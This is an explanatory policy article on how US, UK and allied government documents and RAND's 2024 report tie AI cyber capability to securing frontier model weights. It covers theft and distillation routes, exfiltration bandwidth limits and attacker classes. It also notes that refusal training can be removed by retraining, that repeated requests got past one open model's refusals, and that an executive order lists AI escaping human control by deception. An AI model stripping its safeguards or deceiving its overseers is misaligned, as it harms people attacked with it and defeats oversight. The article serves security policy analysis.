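# Government policy documents that cite AI cyber capability as a reason to protect frontier model weights

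## Why governments connect cyber capability with the security of model weights

Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and several of their allies have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models could carry out cyberattacks, or greatly help the people who do. Many of these governments have also asked AI developers to protect the models' weights from theft. The warning and the request often appear close together in one document, but the warning is only sometimes the reason for the request. In other cases the government's stated reason is commercial property or a lead over China, which would apply even if the models had no cyber capability.

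### What a thief gets

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which is a fixed plan for combining the weights with a user's input. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The trained model's abilities, from translation to writing exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system), come from the weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

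Training is the expensive part of producing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture contains far less information than the weights, so any of the many engineers who have to know it could memorise it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. Frontier weights fill terabytes, so running the model takes a rack of specialised chips, but a state or a rich criminal group can get one.

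The size of the weights file is another reason to protect it rather than other assets, because terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. Access can also be limited, since most of a developer's staff can use a model without being able to read out its full weights. Training data is a weaker candidate for protection because it often comes from public sources.

While the weights sit on the developer's servers, every request passes through equipment that the developer controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, lists the safeguards this makes possible. The developer can monitor for misuse, run classifiers that flag or block dangerous requests, ban users, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, and withdraw the model. These controls don't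 carry over to a copy of the weights run elsewhere. Refusal training does, because it changes the weights themselves so that the model declines harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain them and often undo it easily. No one can cut off the holder of a stolen copy either. The power to cut off access is considerable. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on export controls, treats access to frontier models as a growing part of national cyber defence and describes a world in which suppliers can take it away.

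A stolen model may be more dangerous than a published one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that stolen weights could carry similar risks to published ones, potentially with none of the mitigations. A developer who intends to publish the weights can filter dangerous material out of the training data or test what the model does after hostile retraining, but one who expects to keep them private has less reason to do so.

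### Four ways a dangerous ability can spread

Weight security addresses theft, in which an intruder copies the file over a network, an employee takes it, or someone gets physical access to the machines. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The two statements are compatible if one counts leaks separately from theft by intruders.

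An attacker may not need the weights, because he can open an account with the developer and ask the model for help, perhaps disguising the purpose. AI companies' own security analyses, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, indicate that state-associated groups and other malicious actors already use AI tools in cyber operations. The defence against misuse through accounts is to monitor use and ban offenders. Securing the weights more tightly does not prevent it, since the attacker never obtains them.

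In an open release, the developer chooses to publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model. Nobody can recall the copies after that, and RAND observes that securing any particular copy has no value. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

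The remaining route is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes hostile distillation as sending a proprietary model millions of queries to build a dataset that replicates its behaviour. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this since at least late 2024. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies drew billions of tokens from American models, partly through a grey market of proxy accounts. The agencies' three immediate recommendations were to detect suspicious accounts and prompts, alter the answers given to suspected copiers, and share intelligence between firms. None of these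 involves securing the weights, because distillation requires only a model's outputs.

Distillation also seems to copy less of a model's ability than stealing the weights, which gives the thief all of it at once. The three agencies say that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may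 explain the shortfall. That is plausible but unproven, since the developers also differ in computing power and training methods.

These routes can be combined. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that Chinese developers then spread their own models through open release as a deliberate strategy. Training techniques also leak. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that these techniques are far harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents and conversation. However, someone who steals a technique still has to pay for the computing power to train a model with it.

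### The argument and the evidence it needs

Laid out in steps, the case for protecting weights because of cyberattack runs as follows:

1. The model adds substantially to what attackers can already do.
2. Holding the weights removes the controls that keep attackers from using that ability.
3. Adversaries capable of stealing the weights want them.
4. Present protection would not stop those adversaries.
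5. Therefore the weights need stronger protection.

Evidence for premise 1 has to compare the stolen model with the best one an attacker can download for free. Bengio and colleagues make a similar comparison for open releases, using the term "marginal risk" for the increase in danger over what existing models and other technology already make possible. The Kimi K3 tests are a fair example of such evidence, especially because the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models, and so measured something close to what a thief would have. On a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the older open-weight model GLM-5.2 step 11. But the network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Tests of this kind show what a model can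 do, but a government needs evidence from actual incidents to show how much more harm real attackers do with it. Some incidents have been reported, including what *Sovereign by necessity?* calls the first documented case of a largely autonomous, AI-run espionage campaign. It also matters whether defenders gain as much as attackers from the same models. The security writer ekr (2026), in a working draft of July 2026, thinks that they currently do not, and that attackers may keep the advantage for some time.

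Some people think that open-weight models have already made this argument obsolete. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June 2026 warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that governments can no longer restrict powerful offensive AI to benign users. The Kimi K3 results, published a month later, partly support him. The model completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so the ability to break into small, weakly defended networks had already spread, although the ability to do the hardest exploit work had not. Protecting the weights of a leading model therefore gives defenders with access to it time, probably months, to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

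The easy part of Premise 2 to establish is that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Researchers have shown this repeatedly by retraining models on harmful examples. AISI got past refusals by the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro without retraining it, by repeating the request a few times. The neglected part is that the safeguards must work while the model is still behind the developer's service. If attackers can get the hosted model to help them, they gain less by stealing it. A government that relies on this premise therefore also needs tests of the deployed safeguards.

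The public evidence for premise 3 is mostly indirect. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* reports that the security company CrowdStrike named five China-linked groups that had targeted technology companies, and that it judged AI capabilities to be a likely high-value target. Interest in AI companies is weaker evidence than an attempt to steal the weights themselves, but records of such attempts would mostly be in classified files or the companies' own incident logs. The distillation campaigns show strong demand for the capabilities of American models, but they also show that there are easier ways to pursue those capabilities than stealing weights.

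The evidence is better for premise 4, which needs an assessment of particular defences against a particular class of attacker. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, cites a Financial Times report that assessments put both companies at or below the third of the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. That level of security might stop criminals but would not be enough against highly skilled state hackers. The account is second-hand and does not identify the assessors, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026. Although the company had every reason to sound more confident, it acknowledged there that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

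The four premises together do not determine how much protection is worth its drawbacks. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official whom Mehta cites, wants the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict staff access, but these measures could slow model development. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would take years. They add that companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold, which is a reason for governments to help with security as well as demand it.

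### Other reasons to guard the same file

Weights are valuable property, and developers had a commercial motive to protect them before any government took an interest. Governments now often cite the same motive. Axios reports that when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies about distillation in April 2026, he complained of campaigns to "expose proprietary information". Another common reason is to protect a country's technological lead. The September advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI presents the extraction of proprietary capabilities as a threat to US technological leadership. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, theft of weights can damage the developer's business, erase years of a country's advantage, and let an adversary strip the safeguards and redistribute the model.

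When a government cites "national security", it can be unclear which of these it means. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, distinguishes the protection of American firms from the government's own interest in keeping extracted capabilities away from the Chinese military and intelligence services. That interest may include concern about cyberattacks, but it would apply equally to a model that helps design aircraft.

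The reason for protecting weights affects which models a rule covers and how strong the protection must be. If the reason is property, the rule covers any model worth stealing, including an image generator that can't carry out cyberattacks, and the owner can reasonably decide how much to spend on security. If the reason is the national lead, the rule covers models that are ahead of foreign rivals, and it should extend to chips, techniques and distillation, since a country can lose its lead through those just as surely. If the reason is cyber capability, the rule covers models that could be used to attack other people's computers, regardless of who built them or what they would sell for. The level of protection then has to depend on the potential harm and on the attackers who could cause it, even where the commercial loss would be small.

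A government's position on open release helps show why it wants model weights protected. An owner may give away its property, so a government that protects weights only as property has no reason to object when the developer publishes them. Concern about cyberattacks does give it a reason, because publication gives attackers the same capability that theft would, and gives it to everyone else too. If a government demands strong security for a model because it fears cyberattacks, but would let the developer publish that model the next day, it either has another reason for protecting the weights or has not applied its reasoning consistently.

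### What to ask of each document

A warning about cyberattack may change how a company guards its weights, or it may change nothing. Six questions help to tell which:

1. Whom does the document address? It may be the developers, the government's own agencies, the cloud companies that host models, or any organisation that uses AI.
2. What triggers the duty? A tested level of cyber ability points to the cyber ground. A quantity of computing power used in training is a looser stand-in that catches models for many reasons.
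3. What protection does it name? "Appropriate" security leaves the choice to the company, whereas a list of measures or a named class of attacker gives an outsider something to measure against.
4. Does it bind? A statute does, and so does a contract on those who sign it. Guidance and voluntary pledges do not.
5. Who checks? The developer may mark its own work, or an outside auditor or a government body may inspect it.
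6. What follows failure? The answer can be a fine, the loss of a contract, bad publicity or nothing at all.

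## The first commitments and reporting rules, 2023 to 2024

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven AI companies to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments on safety. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

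*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the agreed text published by the White House, covers cyber capability and model weights under different headings. Cyber capability comes under the first commitment, to "red-team" major new models, in which testers attack them and look for dangerous abilities. The testers were to examine, among other things, how a model could help someone find software flaws, exploit them or run an operation. The text adds that such abilities could also help defenders, and that a company might reasonably want its product to have them.

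In the third commitment, the companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against disloyal insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They would limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The reason given is commercial, as companies would treat the weights as "core intellectual property for their business". The standard for the insider programme is also commercial. It had to match the protection each company gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protected those poorly could meet the standard with a weak programme. The third commitment does not depend on what testers find under the first.

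The scope of the commitments also fits the property reading. In July they covered generative models more powerful than any then on the market, and the models used for comparison included the image generator DALL-E 2 as well as GPT-4. A company well behind the leaders might have had no model in scope. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

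Two phrases do go beyond protecting property. The introduction to the commitments links security to preventing misuse and protecting national security. In the accompanying fact sheet, archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy texts, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies agree that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered", a condition that goes further than protecting property requires. But both phrases are general, and would cover help with a biological weapon as well as help with a cyberattack.

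The White House created no mechanism to check whether the companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using what the companies had published up to the end of 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them on weight security, which had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators, which limits the average to 21%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats.

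These scores measure disclosure. The companies had never promised to publish their security arrangements, and some secrecy about them is sensible. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they had little to protect. The low scores therefore show only that the public had almost no way of knowing how well the weights were guarded.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, which made part of this a legal duty. Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

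The definition gives three examples of such tasks. One is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws in many different targets. The others are helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and escaping human control by deception. Because the list begins with "such as", a model could qualify without any hacking ability.

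The definition in 3(k) also covers models that developers supply with safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the unsafe capabilities, so training a model to refuse would not take it outside the order. This is relevant to theft because the definition depends on the model's underlying capabilities, which a thief can use once he has removed the refusals.

Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, within 90 days, from companies developing such models or showing an intent to. It has three parts:

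- **Training.** Under (A), companies had to report their current and planned training, and how they protected the training process from tampering by "sophisticated threats".
- **Weights.** Under (B), they had to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights", and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them.
- **Test results.** Under (C), they had to report the results of red-teaming. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on such tests, this included any tests of the model's ability to discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them.

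Commerce would thus have received a model's cyber test results and a description of the security protecting its weights from the same company. An official could have compared the two to judge whether the protection matched the danger, but the order did not instruct anyone to do so. It also set no minimum level of protection, so a company could truthfully report weak security and still comply.

The legal basis probably explains much of this. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president ensure American industry can supply the national defence. The Act includes a power to demand information from companies, which supports a reporting duty more easily than a security standard. The Act also shaped the stated purpose of section 4.2(a), which is to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for defence and critical infrastructure.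 Keeping a cyber weapon out of an enemy's hands would fit that purpose, but the section does not mention it.

Section 4.2(b) left Commerce to decide which models were covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, an operation being a single addition or multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters set no special threshold for cyber capability, so whether a model had to be reported depended on the amount of computation used to train it, regardless of what it could do to a computer network.

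The order's most explicit use of cyber capability as a ground comes in section 4.2(c), which is about something else. There Biden invoked a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, first declared in 2015, and directed Commerce to propose a rule for American cloud companies. They would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used in malicious cyber activity. That rule addressed foreigners building their own models on rented American hardware. It would have done nothing to protect the weights of American ones. (Elsewhere the order commissioned a report on openly released weights, which appeared in July 2024.)

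### The proposed reporting rule

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a one-off mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would make the survey regular. BIS thought that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that all or virtually all models then in use were below the 10^26 threshold.

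Take a developer that plans to train a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text, starting in August. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

That is just over the reporting threshold. On a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, the run would take two weeks at full theoretical speed, or five weeks at a more realistic 40% of it. Any faster cluster with fast enough connections between its machines would itself have been reportable.

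By 15 April the developer would have had to email BIS about the planned training run, since each quarterly notice covered the six months ahead. BIS would have replied with questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had to state who owned the weights, who held copies (a cloud company, perhaps) and what protected them, and to hand over its red-team results, including any on exploit writing. If it had no further runs to report, it would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven more quarters.

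Under the draft rule, a company could have reported that its model wrote working exploits in tests and that 400 employees could copy the weights to a laptop. BIS could have returned an incomplete answer for revision within 14 days or asked follow-up questions with a seven-day deadline. But the draft rule set no standard that a complete answer could fail, and it would not have required the company to fix the problem. BIS presented the information as a basis for deciding whether the government needed to take further action.

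BIS gave several reasons for wanting the information. Most of its explanation concerns the defence industry, which would need a supply of reliable advanced models. BIS wanted details of developers' cybersecurity because hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model on which the military depended. This is a reason to protect a model from sabotage whether or not it has any cyber capability. Only BIS's last reason concerns what enemies might do with the models themselves. It asked for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, including exploit development, partly so that the government could ensure that safeguards were in place "to prevent the theft or misuse" of the models by foreign adversaries or non-state actors. Of all the American texts of 2023 and 2024 on these commitments and reports, this passage comes closest to arguing that weights need guarding because of what the model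 can do in an attack, although it lists cyber capability alongside biological weapons and self-replication.

Comments on the draft closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still lists it as a proposal that Commerce has not finalized. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the instruction to collect the reports but did not affect the Defense Production Act itself. As Wang and colleagues point out, nobody revoked the voluntary commitments, so the companies' unenforceable promise to protect their weights outlasted the legal duty to tell the government how they did so.

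### Bletchley, the G7 and Seoul

Other governments also made statements in these months, the best known at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said they were "especially concerned" by the risks of frontier AI "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and saw potential for catastrophic harm. The declaration does not mention model weights or theft. It gives developers a strong responsibility for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". A British government paper on safety processes, published just before the summit, did mention weights, but the countries at the summit did not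 adopt it.

The G7 had issued a code of conduct for developers on 30 October, the day Biden signed his order. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, borrows heavily from the White House commitments, in places word for word. Under Action 1, developers should test for "offensive cyber capabilities", which the code describes in almost the same words as the July commitments. Action 6 covers "securing model weights and, algorithms, servers, and datasets", and again calls for an insider-threat programme that matches the protection a firm gives its most valuable trade secrets.

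The G7's code added to the American text. It covers physical security and calls for regular reviews and a process for managing vulnerabilities. It also adds preventing unauthorised access to preventing unsanctioned release as a reason to store weights securely. The code does not explicitly link a model's cyber capability to the protection of its weights, but it calls on developers to make their cybersecurity "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". A developer whose tests showed strong hacking ability in a model could reasonably conclude that the model's weights needed better protection.

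The code is voluntary, and developers who follow it can report on their own practices through a questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. One section covers risk management and information security. The OECD estimates that a company needs three to four hours to complete the full questionnaire.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the reason for guarding weights changed. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The opening of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House wording on "proprietary and unreleased model weights". But the numbered paragraphs treat weight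 security as a way to limit severe risks. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks became intolerable (paragraph II) and explain how it meant to keep the risks below them, including by "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights" (paragraph III). It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds (paragraph IV).

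Paragraph III of the Seoul text treats weight security as a way of containing a dangerous model, and it requires enough protection to keep the danger within bounds. Commercial value is not a factor, and neither is national advantage, since a Chinese company made the same commitment as its American rivals. The text is also more consistent than its predecessors about open release. Paragraph III covers only unreleased weights, but publishing weights is a way of deploying a model, so paragraph IV would rule it out for a model whose risks the company could not otherwise contain.

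The Seoul commitments do not mention offensive cyber capability. They refer to "severe risks" and let each company decide which risks qualify, with input from its home government where appropriate. Ministers gave little guidance on this. At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gave help with building biological and chemical weapons as its leading example. Each company's own safety framework therefore determined whether the fear of cyberattack was a reason to protect its weights. The companies had promised to publish these frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

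## RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) divides attackers into five classes and describes five levels of security, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. It was published in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul commitments, which did not specify which attackers a company's security controls had to withstand. Some later laws and codes use RAND's levels.

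The report is a think tank study with no official standing, funded by gifts from RAND's supporters. Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Bradley and Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote it with Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs. Government specialists contributed, and in July 2024 officials from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) joined Nevo on a panel about the study, RAND's *AI Security* (2024). But RAND cautioned that the report's conclusions did not necessarily represent the views of the experts' institutions, including the US government.

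### How RAND reached its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two were specialists in insider threats. So 18 of the 32 worked, or had worked, for the kind of company the report advises. They knew which measures were practical, but they also had a stake in what outsiders would come to see as reasonable.

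The researchers also drew on academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage. They compiled 38 ways to steal weights, which they call attack vectors. They included a method if they found a successful real-world use of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public. Readers can't check this testimony, but RAND relied on it for only a few advanced methods.

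Fifteen of the 38 attack vectors are conventional computer intrusion. They involve running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, or bypassing it through a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the weights. Five are specific to AI, including distillation, which RAND counts because its scope covers mimicking weights as well as copying them. The other 18 depend heavily on things outside a company's software, so improving software security alone leaves much of the list unaddressed. Of these, three involve access to isolated or protected networks, for instance by eavesdropping, and three go through suppliers. Seven involve physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover, and five work through people, for example by bribery or extortion.

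### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines its classes by "operational capacity" (OC), using rough upper limits on people, time and money:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
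| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so whether a company can keep China out depends partly on how much China wants its weights.

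RAND then scored each class's chance of success with each attack vector, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Experts gave initial estimates, commented on the pooled results and debated them at in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are a rough centre of the experts' opinions and are less precise than a statistical average.

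Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Training an agent to win a job at the company scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5. RAND assumed a victim with only SL1 security and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remained, so a score of 5 does not mean that the attacker would almost certainly get the weights.

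Each score also refers to a single operation, so even a low score can mean a high risk over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (a score of 1), the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. They differed widely over side-channel attacks, which exploit signals a machine leaks, such as radio emissions, and over how many undisclosed software flaws a state can draw on. The totals are also uncertain. In the main text, RAND counts eight vectors that are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but in the summary it puts the number that only states could use at about a dozen. The scores for states may be too low, because many of the national security experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

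### The five security levels

RAND first assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose class of attacker scored above 1 for the attack it protects against. Under this rule, a company would first need protection against planted job candidates at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

An organisation can get much of SL1 from modern cloud services and sensible settings. It encrypts the weights, controls and logs access to them, and requires more than a password to log in, which should stop amateurs.

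At SL2, which should stop most opportunistic professionals, the weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops. A dedicated system holds the decryption keys, and an accredited outside organisation tests the defences by attacking them. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

SL3 covers insiders and criminal syndicates. The company keeps the weights in a few central locations, and staff can no longer make their own copies. Authorised researchers normally use interfaces that return only a model's outputs, or run their code on a server that limits how much data can leave. Those who need unrestricted direct access work on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should have the limited access, 50 the direct access, and 20 the ability to copy the weights.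 The company checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights every six months. The access limits would disrupt some research, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings require full access to the weights.

The attackers at SL4 are states that can exploit many undisclosed software flaws, so the company stops relying on software alone at critical points. It stores the weights in physically separate setups, with specialised hardware handling every outside connection. It also uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions that could weaken security, and the company vets its investors.

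SL5 is meant to defend against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The weights stay either on a completely isolated network or inside tamperproof devices that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such existing device. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and senior staff get personal protection. The company also maintains eight independent layers of defence, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3, and each layer should hold if all the others fail.

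Nevo and colleagues thought companies could complete most of the urgent measures within about a year if they prioritised them. These included centralising the weights, cutting the number of people with access and starting insider-threat programmes. Measures against the most capable attackers might take five years, a figure they gave only as an example. They judged it infeasible in 2024 to protect a model that was interacting with the internet from such attackers.

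According to RAND, companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. Agencies could recommend trustworthy suppliers, advise on tamperproof hardware and supply the full specifications for protecting top-secret intelligence. At SL4, counterintelligence agencies might also help vet and monitor staff. The report lists what companies should do and leaves government action outside its scope.

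### Limits on outgoing data

Several of these measures take advantage of the size of the weights file. Suppose that an intruder reaches a server holding a one-terabyte model. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying the file takes less than 14 minutes. If the only connection out carries one megabyte per second, it takes:

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

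The defenders then have more than a week to notice a connection running at full capacity and cut it off.

RAND proposes much lower limits. One of its examples for SL3 is a server that returns 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the same theft would take about 285 years. At SL4, hardware would limit the combined output of all continuous connections to a fraction of the weights' size each year, such as 5%. The 1% limit suggested at SL3 is lower but applies only to certain research interfaces, whereas the SL4 limit covers everything that leaves the protected setup.

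A thief may not need the whole file, however. A model often still works well when each weight takes up only four bits, and a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, together these reduce one terabyte to 62.5 gigabytes, which takes about 17 hours to copy at one megabyte per second. Under a limit of 5% of the original file a year, copying takes 15 months, compared with 20 years for the full file. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller.

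Such limits also restrict legitimate use. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year allows about 1.6 kilobytes of output per second. If a token takes four bytes, one protected setup could send out only about four continuous streams of text at 100 tokens per second each. A company could run many setups, each with its own copy of the weights, but would then have more copies to defend. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits: some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to ordinary work.

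At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network. This limit would be weak on its own, since it allows 600 gigabytes a year. Most of the protection comes from requiring several people to review and approve each transfer, and RAND expects transfers to be rare.

### How much depends on cyber capability

Very little of the analysis in RAND's 2024 report relies on AI cyber capability as a reason to protect model weights. The introduction cites the Bletchley Declaration in naming cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas where people might misuse AI. It adds that national security risks give the public an interest in protecting weights, beyond the companies' commercial motive. The report's attack vectors, scores and measures do not depend on what the stolen model can do. They would be the same for a model that writes exploits as for an equally sought-after model that designs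 drugs.

RAND leaves it to others to assess how dangerous any particular model is, and describes such assessment as a young field. Nevo and colleagues say the right level of security depends partly on a model's capabilities, whether those capabilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get comparable ones elsewhere. They acknowledge a lively debate about how much protection different models need, if any.

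The report therefore supports only part of the case for protecting weights because of a model's cyber capability. Governments can use it to judge whether a company's current security would stop a given attacker. But a government that wants SL4 for a model because of its hacking ability still needs evidence of that ability from tests of the model.

AI cyber capability can also help attackers steal weights. RAND classifies attackers by their people, time and money, but a model that finds and exploits software flaws could let ten criminals do work that once needed a much larger team. Defences that would have stopped an OC3 group in 2024 might then fail against a group of the same size and budget. RAND noted that its scores described what was feasible at the time and that some could change substantially. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later policy proposal, Nevo expects AI models to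 give less-resourced attackers increasing help. This is a reason to protect any valuable weights, including those of a model with no hacking ability, because a thief can use a different model to steal them.

### From SL5 to a draft standard

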